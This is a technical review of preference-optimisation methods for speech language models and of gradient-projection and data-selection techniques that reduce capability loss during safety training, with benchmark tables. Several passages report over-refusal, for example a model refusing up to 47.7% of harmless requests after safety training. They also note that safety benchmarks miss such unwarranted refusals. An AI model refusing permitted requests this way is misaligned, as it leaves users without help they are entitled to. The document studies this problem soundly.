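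Suppose a rejected answer has 40 text tokens and 125 speech tokens, and its only fault is a wrong date. The date takes up two or three text tokens, but DPO pushes down all 165 tokens with the same weight. Most of the speech tokens it suppresses produce good-sounding speech. Training can also lower the loss by increasing $m_{\text{speech}}$ alone, without making the model better at dates.

Chen and colleagues' method of building preference pairs adds to the problem. The model gave eight spoken answers to each prompt, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for content and again for voice. The answer with the highest average was chosen and the one with the lowest was rejected, provided the averages differed by at least 0.5. An answer that scores 5 for content and 3 for voice is therefore preferred to one that scores 2 for content and 4 for voice, and DPO over all tokens then trains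 the model away from the better voice.

Automatic judges are also poor at ranking voices. Chen and colleagues compared several judges with human raters on repeated answers to the same prompts. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, which they used as a reward model, the rank correlation with human raters was 0.50 for the content of VITA-Audio's answers but 0.15 for the voice. For Kimi-Audio's answers, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.29. The answers also varied less in voice than in content, so the judge had smaller differences to detect.

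### What SFT and DPO each damaged

The training set's 13,510 spoken instructions included 2,150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 2,000 science questions from ARC, and several thousand items on repeating speech, emotional dialogue and control of volume or pace. Because the training included reasoning, a fall in reasoning scores here isn't strictly collateral degradation.

Chen and colleagues call the two groups of tests "IQ" and "EQ". The IQ tests, OpenAudioBench and VoiceBench, give the model spoken questions but grade only its text. The EQ test, VStyle, has Gemini-2.5-Pro judge the speech itself. According to *TASTE2* (2026), three of VStyle's four categories specify the style the user wants, and the fourth tests whether the model responds with empathy without being asked.

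The comparison also includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method. The model gives several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable. Like DPO, GRPO applies one judgement to all the tokens in an answer, though it doesn't use preference pairs.

In the table, IQ is the average score on four VoiceBench tests of knowledge, science, reasoning and instruction-following. AdvBench is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused.

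| Model | Training | OpenAudioBench | IQ | AdvBench | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio | Before | 55.0 | 51.9 | 94.1 | 2.55 |
| | SFT | 50.7 | 50.0 | 99.2 | 2.59 |
| | DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 48.3 | 65.0 | 1.22 |
| | DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 2.56 |
| | GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 2.43 |
| | GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 53.1 | 96.3 | 2.56 |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 47.4 | 48.8 | 98.8 | – |
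| | Adaptive mix | 57.6 | 55.2 | 97.1 | 2.91 |
| Kimi-Audio | Before | 69.1 | 67.8 | 100.0 | 2.56 |
| | SFT | 64.9 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 2.71 |
| | DPO, all tokens | 61.8 | 62.4 | 88.5 | 1.70 |
| | GRPO, all tokens | 69.2 | 69.0 | 100.0 | 2.65 |
| | Adaptive mix | 70.8 | 72.2 | 99.5 | 2.90 |

SFT lowered each model's OpenAudioBench score by about 4 points but slightly improved its speech. On that benchmark's reasoning test, VITA-Audio fell from 44.2 to 38.4 and Kimi-Audio from 58.0 to 52.8, even though the SFT data contained thousands of reasoning problems. Chen and colleagues think that a small dataset covering so many subjects produced conflicting gradients and overwrote what the models had learned in pretraining. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) proposes, more generally, that fine-tuning on speech disrupts text abilities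 by changing which weights matter most.

DPO over all tokens reduced both models' expressiveness as well as their reasoning, and VITA-Audio's VStyle score ended near the bottom of the scale. These runs had no SFT stage, so SFT can't have caused the losses.

The 20-point fall on OpenAudioBench may overstate the harm to VITA-Audio's reasoning. About 40% of the points lost across the benchmark's five tests came from Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where the score fell from 60.6 to 20.1. On VoiceBench's Alpaca questions, the same model fell only from 3.83 to 3.60 out of 5. A real loss of ability that large should show up on both, so part of the larger drop may come from the form of the answers or the grading.

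Limiting DPO to text tokens means leaving $m_{\text{speech}}$ out of the loss. On VITA-Audio, this removed the damage to speech and nearly all of the drop on OpenAudioBench, but it hardly helped on two of the tests in the IQ average. The knowledge score (MMSU) fell from 48.7 before training to 44.7 after DPO on all tokens and 45.6 after DPO on text tokens. The science score (OBQA) fell from 74.3 to 69.2 with all tokens and 69.7 with text tokens. These drops don't show in the average because instruction-following rose by 6.6 points.

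Refusals of harmful requests also stayed far below their starting level, at 71.3% compared with 94.1%. Only 74 of the 13,510 prompts came from the safety sets, so this drop is closer to collateral degradation than the reasoning losses are. Leaving out the speech tokens keeps preferences about content from affecting the voice, but it doesn't prevent training on one text ability from weakening another.

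GRPO did far less harm than DPO even when it was applied to all tokens, so the choice of tokens can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty and used fresh answers throughout. Chen and colleagues don't report $\beta$ for their DPO runs, so it is hard to tell how much keeping the model closer to the reference model would have helped.

### The adaptive mix

SFT improved the speech but hurt reasoning, while GRPO on text tokens improved reasoning and left the speech unchanged. Chen and colleagues combined the two in one loss:

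$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The SFT part covers both text and speech tokens, much like an SFT retention term, and the GRPO part covers only text. The weight $\lambda_t$ changes during training. At each step the model gives four spoken answers to a prompt, and Gemini-2.5-Pro listens to them and scores each from 1 to 5. The scores $R$ set a provisional weight:

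$$\lambda^{\text{raw}} = 0.8 \cdot \sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}$$

The sigmoid factor is small when even the best answer is poor. The variance factor is small when the answers are about equally good, because the reward model then has little to tell apart. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the first factor rises. With $k = 1$, some made-up groups of scores give these weights:

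| Scores | Provisional weight on GRPO |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.01 |
| 2, 4, 4, 5 | 0.21 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0.70 |

The weight used at each step is 90% of the previous step's weight plus 10% of the provisional one, so a single prompt has little influence. SFT's weight is always at least 20% of the total.

Oddly, four perfect answers push the balance towards SFT, the part of the loss that lowered reasoning scores when used alone, because their scores have no variance. In practice, Chen and colleagues saw the weight on preference training rise from 0.1–0.2 early in training to 0.35–0.55 at the end. A weight of 0.35 requires an average variance of at least 1.75, while human ratings of VITA-Audio's answers had a variance of 1.07 for content. The reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt must therefore have varied widely late in training.

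### Which parts of the mix mattered

All the ablations used VITA-Audio. "Share of GRPO" is $\lambda_t$, and the other runs in the main table give the scores for each part alone.

| Tokens under GRPO | Share of GRPO | IQ | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fixed at 0.5 | 48.70 | 2.48 |
| All | Adaptive | 48.84 | 2.50 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.5 | 52.60 | 2.60 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.3 | 49.94 | 2.72 |
| Text | Adaptive, no smoothing | 53.15 | 2.53 |
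| Text | Adaptive, smoothed | 55.24 | 2.92 |

Restricting GRPO to text tokens raised the IQ average by about 4 points at the same fixed weight. The adaptive weight gave almost no benefit when GRPO covered all tokens. SFT also mattered, since GRPO on text tokens reached only 53.1 and 2.56 without SFT.

The evidence for adapting the weight to each group of answers is weaker. Without smoothing, the adaptive version did about as well as a fixed half-and-half mix. Most of its advantage appeared only with smoothing, which makes the weight change slowly, but too much smoothing (keeping 99% of the previous weight) cut the IQ average to 50.95. A preset schedule that raised the weight from about 0.15 to 0.45 might have worked as well, but Chen and colleagues did not try one. They also report no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

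Gemini-2.5-Pro was both the reward model in training and the judge on VStyle, which weakens the VStyle results as evidence. This is partly addressed by a blind comparison on 80 items, in which human raters found the adaptive mix's speech more natural than the original VITA-Audio's in 66% of cases and less natural in 20%. Better wording also seems to raise VStyle scores, since DPO on text tokens alone increased VITA-Audio's empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38.

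### How far the result generalises

Results from two base models are weak evidence for a general claim about audio, and the two models are not fully independent, because both use speech tokens from an earlier model, GLM-4-Voice. Chen and colleagues ran the text-only DPO test and the ablations only on VITA-Audio. Their Kimi-Audio results support the claims that DPO over all tokens does harm and that the adaptive mix helps, but they don't show that the benefit comes from leaving out the speech tokens.

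Better evidence for that comes from Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained it on 93,490 preference pairs built from users' conversations and transcribed its spoken answers for grading. The first column averages three question-answering tests, and the second averages two safety tests.

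| Training | Questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| DPO, text tokens | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO, text and speech in one margin | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO, separate losses for text and speech | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO on text, imitation of chosen speech | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Including the speech tokens turned a gain of 3 points on the questions into a small loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers had better content and timing but did not necessarily sound better. The last row raises a problem for *WavAlign*, whose SFT term trains the model to imitate good speech. Here, such imitation led to a score almost 5 points lower than DPO on text alone.

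*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) also drops speech tokens from DPO, after finding that its 130-billion-parameter model's text and speech no longer matched. The paper gives no scores for the comparison.

The adaptive mix did less well on a third base model. In *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Step-Audio-2-mini on emotional conversations in Chinese, and the methods they tested included a hybrid modelled on *WavAlign*. Of the four measures below, all scored from 0 to 100, the first two grade the text and the last two grade the emotion in the voice.

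| Training | Meets the user's intent | Response quality | Emotion accuracy | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.7 | 84.0 | 88.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 91.3 | 83.5 | 89.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 92.0 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 49.4 |
| *WavAlign*-style hybrid | 87.6 | 80.4 | 72.9 | 45.4 |
| ALPO | 92.3 | 85.5 | 88.7 | 51.9 |

The hybrid scored below plain SFT on three of the four measures, and GRPO on all tokens beat the hybrid on all four. Lin and colleagues ran each method once and tested only the task they trained for, so their results don't show whether the models lost other abilities. They do show that training speech tokens on preferences need not make a model's speech collapse. Their DPO pairs contained the same words spoken with different emotional intensity, so the label described the sound directly.

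ALPO, their own method, scores text and voice separately and applies each score only to the matching tokens. When they kept the separate scores but applied both to every token, the results were no better overall than ordinary GRPO's. *DuraS2ST* (2026) uses a similar rule in speech translation, where a penalty for speaking too long affects only the speech tokens, not the model's written reasoning. For labels about content, the rule means training only on text tokens, but a developer with reliable labels for the voice has less reason to leave out the speech tokens.

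## Safety training with gradients that spare other abilities

Safety training often uses preference pairs in which the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected answer complies. A model trained this way may also get worse at reasoning or at following harmless instructions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. Its method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), removes from each safety update the part that would change the model's loss on a small set of general tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain DPO lowered the IFEval score from 67.3 to 41.2, while DPO with OGPSA lowered it only to 63.8.

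### Removing a direction from an update

By the inner-product formula for interference, a small training step leaves a loss unchanged if the step is at right angles to that loss's gradient. OGPSA uses this fact as follows:

1. Developers pick a few hundred reference examples of the abilities they want to keep. Sun and colleagues used 200 from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and 200 from HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, for truthfulness.
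2. The training program computes the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set and turns the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$.
3. At each training step, it subtracts from the safety gradient $g$ the components along those directions:

$$\tilde g = g - \langle g, u_1\rangle u_1 - \langle g, u_2\rangle u_2$$

The model then trains on $\tilde g$ instead of $g$. This direction lowers the safety loss faster than any other that leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. The program recomputes $u_1$ and $u_2$ every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in SFT.

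Suppose a model has two weights and the general loss has gradient $(3, 4)$, so the single reference direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the safety loss has gradient $g = (1, -2)$, then $\langle g, u\rangle = -1$ and the projected gradient is $(1, -2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$. The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.01 for this gradient and for a second safety gradient, $(2, 1)$, whose inner product with $u$ is positive.

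| Safety gradient | Step | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2), in conflict | Plain | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| | Projected | −0.04 | 0 |
| (2, 1), in agreement | Plain | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| | Projected | −0.01 | 0 |

The projection prevents harm to general ability when the gradients conflict, though it reduces safety progress by a fifth. When the gradients agree, it removes most of the safety progress and the improvement in general ability that would have come with it. In a model with billions of weights, removing two directions may take away very little of the gradient. Sun and colleagues leave measuring such conflicts to future work.

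### Results on Llama and Qwen

The safety data was 10,000 examples from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals, and the rejected answer was the most unsafe one in the dataset. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with mixing in 10,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback and with averaging the weights from before and after DPO.

In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests disguised with two jailbreak methods. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on text altered to mislead the model. The averages cover all four safety tests and all six general ones.

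| Model | Training | StrongReject | Safety average | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 56.6 | 62.7 | 1.90 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 72.9 | 0.25 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| | DPO, general data | 57.3 | 56.5 | 2.59 | 71.4 | 64.5 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| | DPO, averaged weights | 73.2 | 70.2 | 1.27 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 45.4 | 48.5 |
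| | DPO, OGPSA | 85.9 | 73.8 | 3.05 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 44.8 | 55.8 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 | 56.9 |
| | DPO | 63.6 | 72.6 | 1.57 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 55.3 |
| | DPO, general data | 46.9 | 60.9 | 3.29 | 73.2 | 62.9 | 76.7 | 56.0 |
| | DPO, averaged weights | 50.1 | 63.3 | 2.59 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| | DPO, OGPSA | 72.6 | 78.9 | 3.35 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

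On Llama, OGPSA recovered almost all of the 9 points that the general average lost under DPO, but it lost 12 points on StrongReject. Averaging the weights did nearly as well on general ability but lost twice as many points on StrongReject. Mixing in the general pairs preserved Llama's other abilities but eliminated the safety gain, though Sun and colleagues tried only an equal mix.

DPO damaged Qwen so little that there was not much to repair. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast between model families. DPO on safety pairs lowered the GSM8K score from 75.4 to 62.6 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only from 81.7 to 80.7 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

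*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports a headline "average gain" of 24.9% for OGPSA on Llama, compared with 4.5% for plain DPO. This figure averages relative changes over all ten tests, so the rise from 1.90 to 3.05 on SimpleQA counts as a 61% gain. SimpleQA and WildChat, a test of refusals in toxic conversations, account for over 80% of the total. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

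The safety tests also reward refusal but don't measure unwarranted refusals. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe questions. A model that refused everything would do badly on IFEval, but one that refused harmless questions only when they contained alarming words could go undetected.

OGPSA is fairly fast. An SFT run with it took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and just over 4 hours for SFT with the general data mixed in.

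### Projecting away from the rejected answer

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, a course project, Won, Kim and Kim (2024) used projection without any general data. They trained Mistral-7B on general preferences rather than refusals. They first ran DPO with four values of $\beta$ and found that benchmark scores fell most when the chosen answers lost the most log-probability. This link may not be causal, since a smaller $\beta$ or longer training could cause both drops.

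Their method, OGD, moves the weights in the direction

$$g_w - \frac{\max(0, \langle g_w, g_l\rangle)}{\|g_l\|^2}\, g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, averaged over a batch. If making the chosen answers more likely would also make the rejected ones more likely, OGD removes the part responsible. Otherwise it simply imitates the chosen answers. OGPSA takes the safety gradient and removes its component along the gradients of general tasks, while OGD takes the chosen answers' gradient and removes its component along the rejected answers' gradient.

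Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have gradients $g_w = (2, 1)$ and $g_l = (3, 4)$. DPO moves along $g_w - g_l = (-1, -3)$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to −5 and −15, so both answers become less likely. OGD moves along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which changes them in proportion to +1 and 0, so only the chosen answer becomes more likely. But OGD does nothing to protect arithmetic. If the right answer to a sum had the gradient $(0, 1)$, OGD would make it less likely, while imitating the chosen answer would make it more likely.

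Won and colleagues measured the average relative drop in score across eight benchmarks, counting any gain as zero. For each dataset, the table compares OGD with the DPO run that had the highest win rate.

| Preference pairs | Training | Arena-Hard win rate | Average benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air | DPO | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| | OGD | 27.1% | 2.6% |
| Magpie-Pro | DPO | 27.4% | 22.6% |
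| | OGD | 26.0% | 0.2% |

OGD greatly reduces the loss of other abilities, but it also learned less than DPO on Magpie-Air. Won and colleagues call two models comparable if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and on that dataset the Arena-Hard intervals do not (24.6–29.2 for OGD, 31.1–35.1 for DPO). The experiment also did not include ordinary SFT on the chosen answers. OGD is designed to make those answers more likely at every step, so most of the benefit might come from imitating them, and very little from the projection.

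### The safety tax in reasoning models

The best-known figures on how much ability models lose in safety training come from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used SFT without preference pairs. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length before it answers, for five passes over 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. DirectRefusal gives every harmful question the same short passage of reasoning and then a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning.

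| Model | Average of three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SFT on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. The model may have learned to cut its reasoning short on every question. If so, it could still have much of the skill. The learning rate was also 50 times what Sun, Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, so the 31-point fall can't be used to predict the effect of training on safety pairs.

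Several teams have since tried to protect reasoning during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a blunt approach that freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses projection with reinforcement learning, and changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. In the two-weight example, it would change $(1, -2)$ but not $(2, 1)$, which avoids OGPSA's waste.

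However, SAVeR² also keeps only the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of it. This excludes the problems on which safety training is most likely to harm performance.

Sun, Liu and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average over five general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. But the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, even though the reasoning data included code. Training without the projection gave 32.5, so the model solved only about two more problems with it. The model also refused 22.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%. Without harmless prompts in the training data, it refused 47.7%.

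### Why the directions need refreshing

The protection holds only near the weights at which the program computed the reference gradients. Suppose the general loss in the two-weight example is $(a^2 + b^2)/2$ for weights $a$ and $b$. At the point $(3, 4)$, its gradient is $(3, 4)$, as before. The projected step has a length of 0.02 and is at right angles to this gradient, but the loss is shaped like a bowl, so a straight line in that direction slowly climbs its side. After 100 steps of the same length, the general loss has risen by:

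- 2.0 if the program never recomputes the direction
- 0.10 if it does so every 5 steps
- 0.02 if it does so at every step.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in DPO on Qwen, in a run of roughly 80 steps.

| Reference directions | SimpleQA | StrongReject | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 1.57 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| Never recomputed | 1.50 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
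| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.6 | 63.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 80.6 | 59.9 |

Without refreshing, the SimpleQA benefit disappeared. The IFEval differences may be due to chance, since that score also rose and fell by about 3 points when Sun, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of reference examples. The rise on StrongReject is harder to explain because, to first order, a projected step can't lower the safety training loss faster than a plain one with the same learning rate. The theory therefore doesn't predict that more frequent projection would make the model safer.

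In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse the reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. They prove that, under certain conditions, curvature bends training towards sensitive directions that the first steps avoided. Early in training, the damage to safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

They conclude that projection gives false reassurance, but their theorem applies to training without projection. If every step excluded the same directions, the weights could not drift along them. The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions change, and refreshing them often reduces that danger but does not remove it.

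### Choosing which abilities to protect

A reference set can protect an ability only if its gradients overlap with that ability's. In DPO on Qwen, using only the helpfulness examples left SimpleQA at 1.94, while using only the truthfulness examples raised it to 3.17. Neither set contained deliberately misleading text of the kind AdvGLUE tests, and when SFT lowered Qwen's AdvGLUE score from 77.6 to 69.5, OGPSA recovered only 0.2 points. Yet on Llama, OGPSA more than reversed the drop DPO caused on the same test, so developers can't easily predict from the subject of the examples which abilities those examples will protect.

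Sun, Zhang and colleagues also replaced all the reference data with 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The SimpleQA score, which SFT had cut from 3.33 to 0.79, recovered to 3.44. Mathematics problems contain hardly any of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so SFT had probably not erased those facts. It may instead have made the model decline questions it could have answered, and training on examples of answered questions, on almost any subject, might counteract that.

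Niu and colleagues protect the model's internal computations instead of a few loss gradients. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Their method, NSPO, records the inputs $K$ that 1,000 general examples produce and allows only changes $\Delta$ to the matrix for which

$$\Delta K = 0$$

If this held exactly in every layer, no amount of training would change the model's output on those examples, though it could still change the output on other inputs. In practice, the examples use almost every direction to some extent, so Niu and colleagues treat the least-used ones as unused.

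NSPO trains with reinforcement learning, so comparing it with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. A better comparison is with the same training without the projection, which made the models safer but clearly worse at general tasks. Adding a KL penalty prevented much of that loss but also removed much of the safety gain, as in the InstructGPT runs. With NSPO, Llama's GSM8K score was 76.4, slightly above its starting point, and its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 34.2% to 16.8%. The reference data came partly from GSM8K but not from MATH, and Llama's MATH score still fell only slightly, from 27.6 to 27.1.

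Protecting more abilities leaves fewer directions in which safety training can change the model. When Niu and colleagues increased the reference set from 500 to 2,000 examples, general scores rose but safety got worse.

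## Which preference pairs do the damage

OGPSA and NSPO keep all the training data and change what the model learns from it, but a developer can also keep ordinary DPO and change the preference pairs. Kim and colleagues' BALIGN method scores every pair for risk and trains on the 5% with the lowest risk. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the average drop in scores across five benchmarks from 5.35 points to 0.86. Training on a random 5% reduced the drop to 2.09, so much of the benefit came from using less data.

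### How BALIGN scores a pair

BALIGN combines three features. The reference margin measures how strongly the reference model already favours the chosen answer, per token:

$$\Delta p = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

In the earlier worked example, the chosen and rejected answers started with log-probabilities of −42 and −40. With 20 tokens each, the per-token averages are −2.1 and −2.0, and the reference margin is −0.1. The preference margin $m$ instead measures change during training, so it starts at zero for every pair.

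Kim and colleagues expect trouble at both extremes. If the reference model already strongly favours the chosen answer, the pair teaches it little but still moves the weights. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that preference takes a large change. The risk score is

$$\alpha\max(0, -\Delta p) + (1-\alpha)\max(0, \Delta p)$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value for Llama, a margin of +0.1 scores 0.075 and a margin of −0.1 scores 0.025.

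The length score has the same form, with the difference in tokens, $\Delta\ell = |y_w| - |y_l|$, in place of $\Delta p$. On Llama it is simply half the absolute difference. To see why length matters, let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the average change in log-probability per token for each answer since training began. The preference margin is then

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (r_w - r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar\ell$ are the averages of the two answers' values. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300. Lowering the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02 raises the margin by 4, although the model has learned nothing about quality. Both answers have also become less likely, so a large difference in length makes likelihood displacement easy.

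The third score is word overlap with general-ability data. TF-IDF turns a text into a vector of word counts in which rare words count for more. BALIGN does this for each pair's prompt and chosen answer, $v_i$, and for a set $G$ of examples from the general benchmarks, then averages the cosine similarities:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} \frac{\langle v_i, v_j\rangle}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

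BALIGN rescales each score to a range of 0 to 1, adds the scores together (with double weight on word overlap for Qwen) and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. This requires at most one pass of the reference model over the data and no gradients.

### Training on one bucket at a time

To test the scores separately, Kim and colleagues sorted pairs from HH-RLHF by each score, split each sorted list into five equal buckets and trained a copy of Llama on each bucket. The table shows the loss on the same five benchmarks as before ($F$) and the gain in preference accuracy ($R$), both in points.

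| Bucket | Loss: reference margin | Loss: length | Loss: word overlap | Gain: reference margin | Gain: length | Gain: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 3.46 | 2.95 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.61 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 3.12 | 1.67 |

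The loss rises steadily across the first four reference-margin buckets and then jumps to 3.48 in the fifth, where the gain is also small. Across the length buckets, the loss mostly rises but dips in the fourth. For word overlap, the loss shows no clear trend, but the gain falls.

The small steps could be noise, because each bucket has only one result and a single HumanEval program changes the five-benchmark average by 0.12 points. The whole rise from 0.08 to 0.84 is equivalent to about six programs. The jump to 3.48 is much harder to attribute to chance.

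Losses also seem to accumulate with more data, while gains do not. The five reference-margin losses add up to 5.29 points, close to the 5.35 that Llama lost when it trained on all the helpfulness pairs. But several buckets produced about as much gain on their own as the full set's 3.76. (The size of the gains suggests that the buckets came from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, though the paper doesn't specify this.)

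### The comparison with other selection methods

In the main comparison, every method selected 5% of the pairs, about 2,200 for helpfulness and 2,100 for harmlessness. Each cell lists the loss on the same five benchmarks, then the gain.

| Pairs used | Llama, helpful | Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
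| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| DSIR | 1.97 / 1.80 | 1.22 / 1.66 | 1.76 / 5.52 | 0.66 / 3.72 |
| LESS | 4.68 / 2.50 | 1.68 / 0.77 | 2.02 / 3.94 | 1.59 / 4.51 |
| TSDS | 1.26 / 2.92 | 1.10 / 1.71 | 1.77 / 5.38 | 0.76 / 2.85 |
| NICE | 3.68 / 3.41 | 0.94 / 1.24 | 2.09 / 4.33 | 2.09 / 3.99 |
| GrADS | 2.37 / 3.37 | 1.30 / 1.24 | 1.18 / 6.52 | 0.73 / 5.30 |
| OGS | 1.07 / 2.09 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
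| Selective DPO | 5.18 / 5.64 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| BeeS | 3.54 / 4.36 | 1.24 / 2.86 | 3.00 / 9.37 | 1.13 / 6.52 |
| PD | 4.19 / 4.61 | 1.45 / 3.46 | 3.26 / 9.72 | 0.72 / 5.43 |
| BALIGN | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

The Selective DPO row is the best evidence that the choice of pairs matters. This method keeps only the pairs that are easiest for other DPO-trained models. On Llama, training on these pairs, 5% of the dataset, did almost as much damage as training on all of it. This fits the suspicion about easy pairs in the image experiments. It also fits the squeezing effect, since the rejected answer is often already unlikely when the reference margin is large and positive, but nobody has tested whether squeezing is the cause here.

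OGS resembles OGPSA, but it selects data instead of editing updates. It keeps pairs whose gradients are at right angles to a general-ability gradient. On the helpfulness pairs, the models kept most of their other abilities but learned little, and Qwen's preference accuracy fell.

BALIGN had the smallest loss in all four columns, but its advantage over a random sample is less certain than the table suggests. In three columns, HumanEval accounts for over 80% of the difference in loss, and the HumanEval gaps are nine, five and four programs. In the fourth, Llama on harmlessness, the two losses are nearly equal. BALIGN has a clearer advantage over random selection in preference accuracy, where it gained between 1.5 and 4.9 points more.

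Kim and colleagues also used harsh training settings, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate at which SimPO badly damaged Llama's mathematical ability, and three passes over the data. Gentler training might cause much less damage for any selection method to prevent.

### Problems with the explanation

Kim and colleagues argue that a preference pair sharing many words with general-ability data updates the same weights as that data and interferes with it. They expect a pair with unusual words to have a gradient nearly perpendicular to that of the general-ability data and do no harm. They did not measure the gradients to test this. Texts with almost the same vocabulary, such as "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 15", can have very different gradients.

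Their own results also count against the idea that word overlap causes interference, since the high-overlap buckets should then have lost the most general ability, but their losses were about average. Overlapping gradients can help as well as hurt, which is probably why pretraining text protected InstructGPT. A simpler explanation for the falling gain is that the held-out pairs are ordinary conversations, and training on pairs that read like exam questions prepares a model poorly for them.

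The overlap score is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. Without it, BALIGN's gain on Llama's helpfulness pairs fell from 4.61 to 2.39 points.

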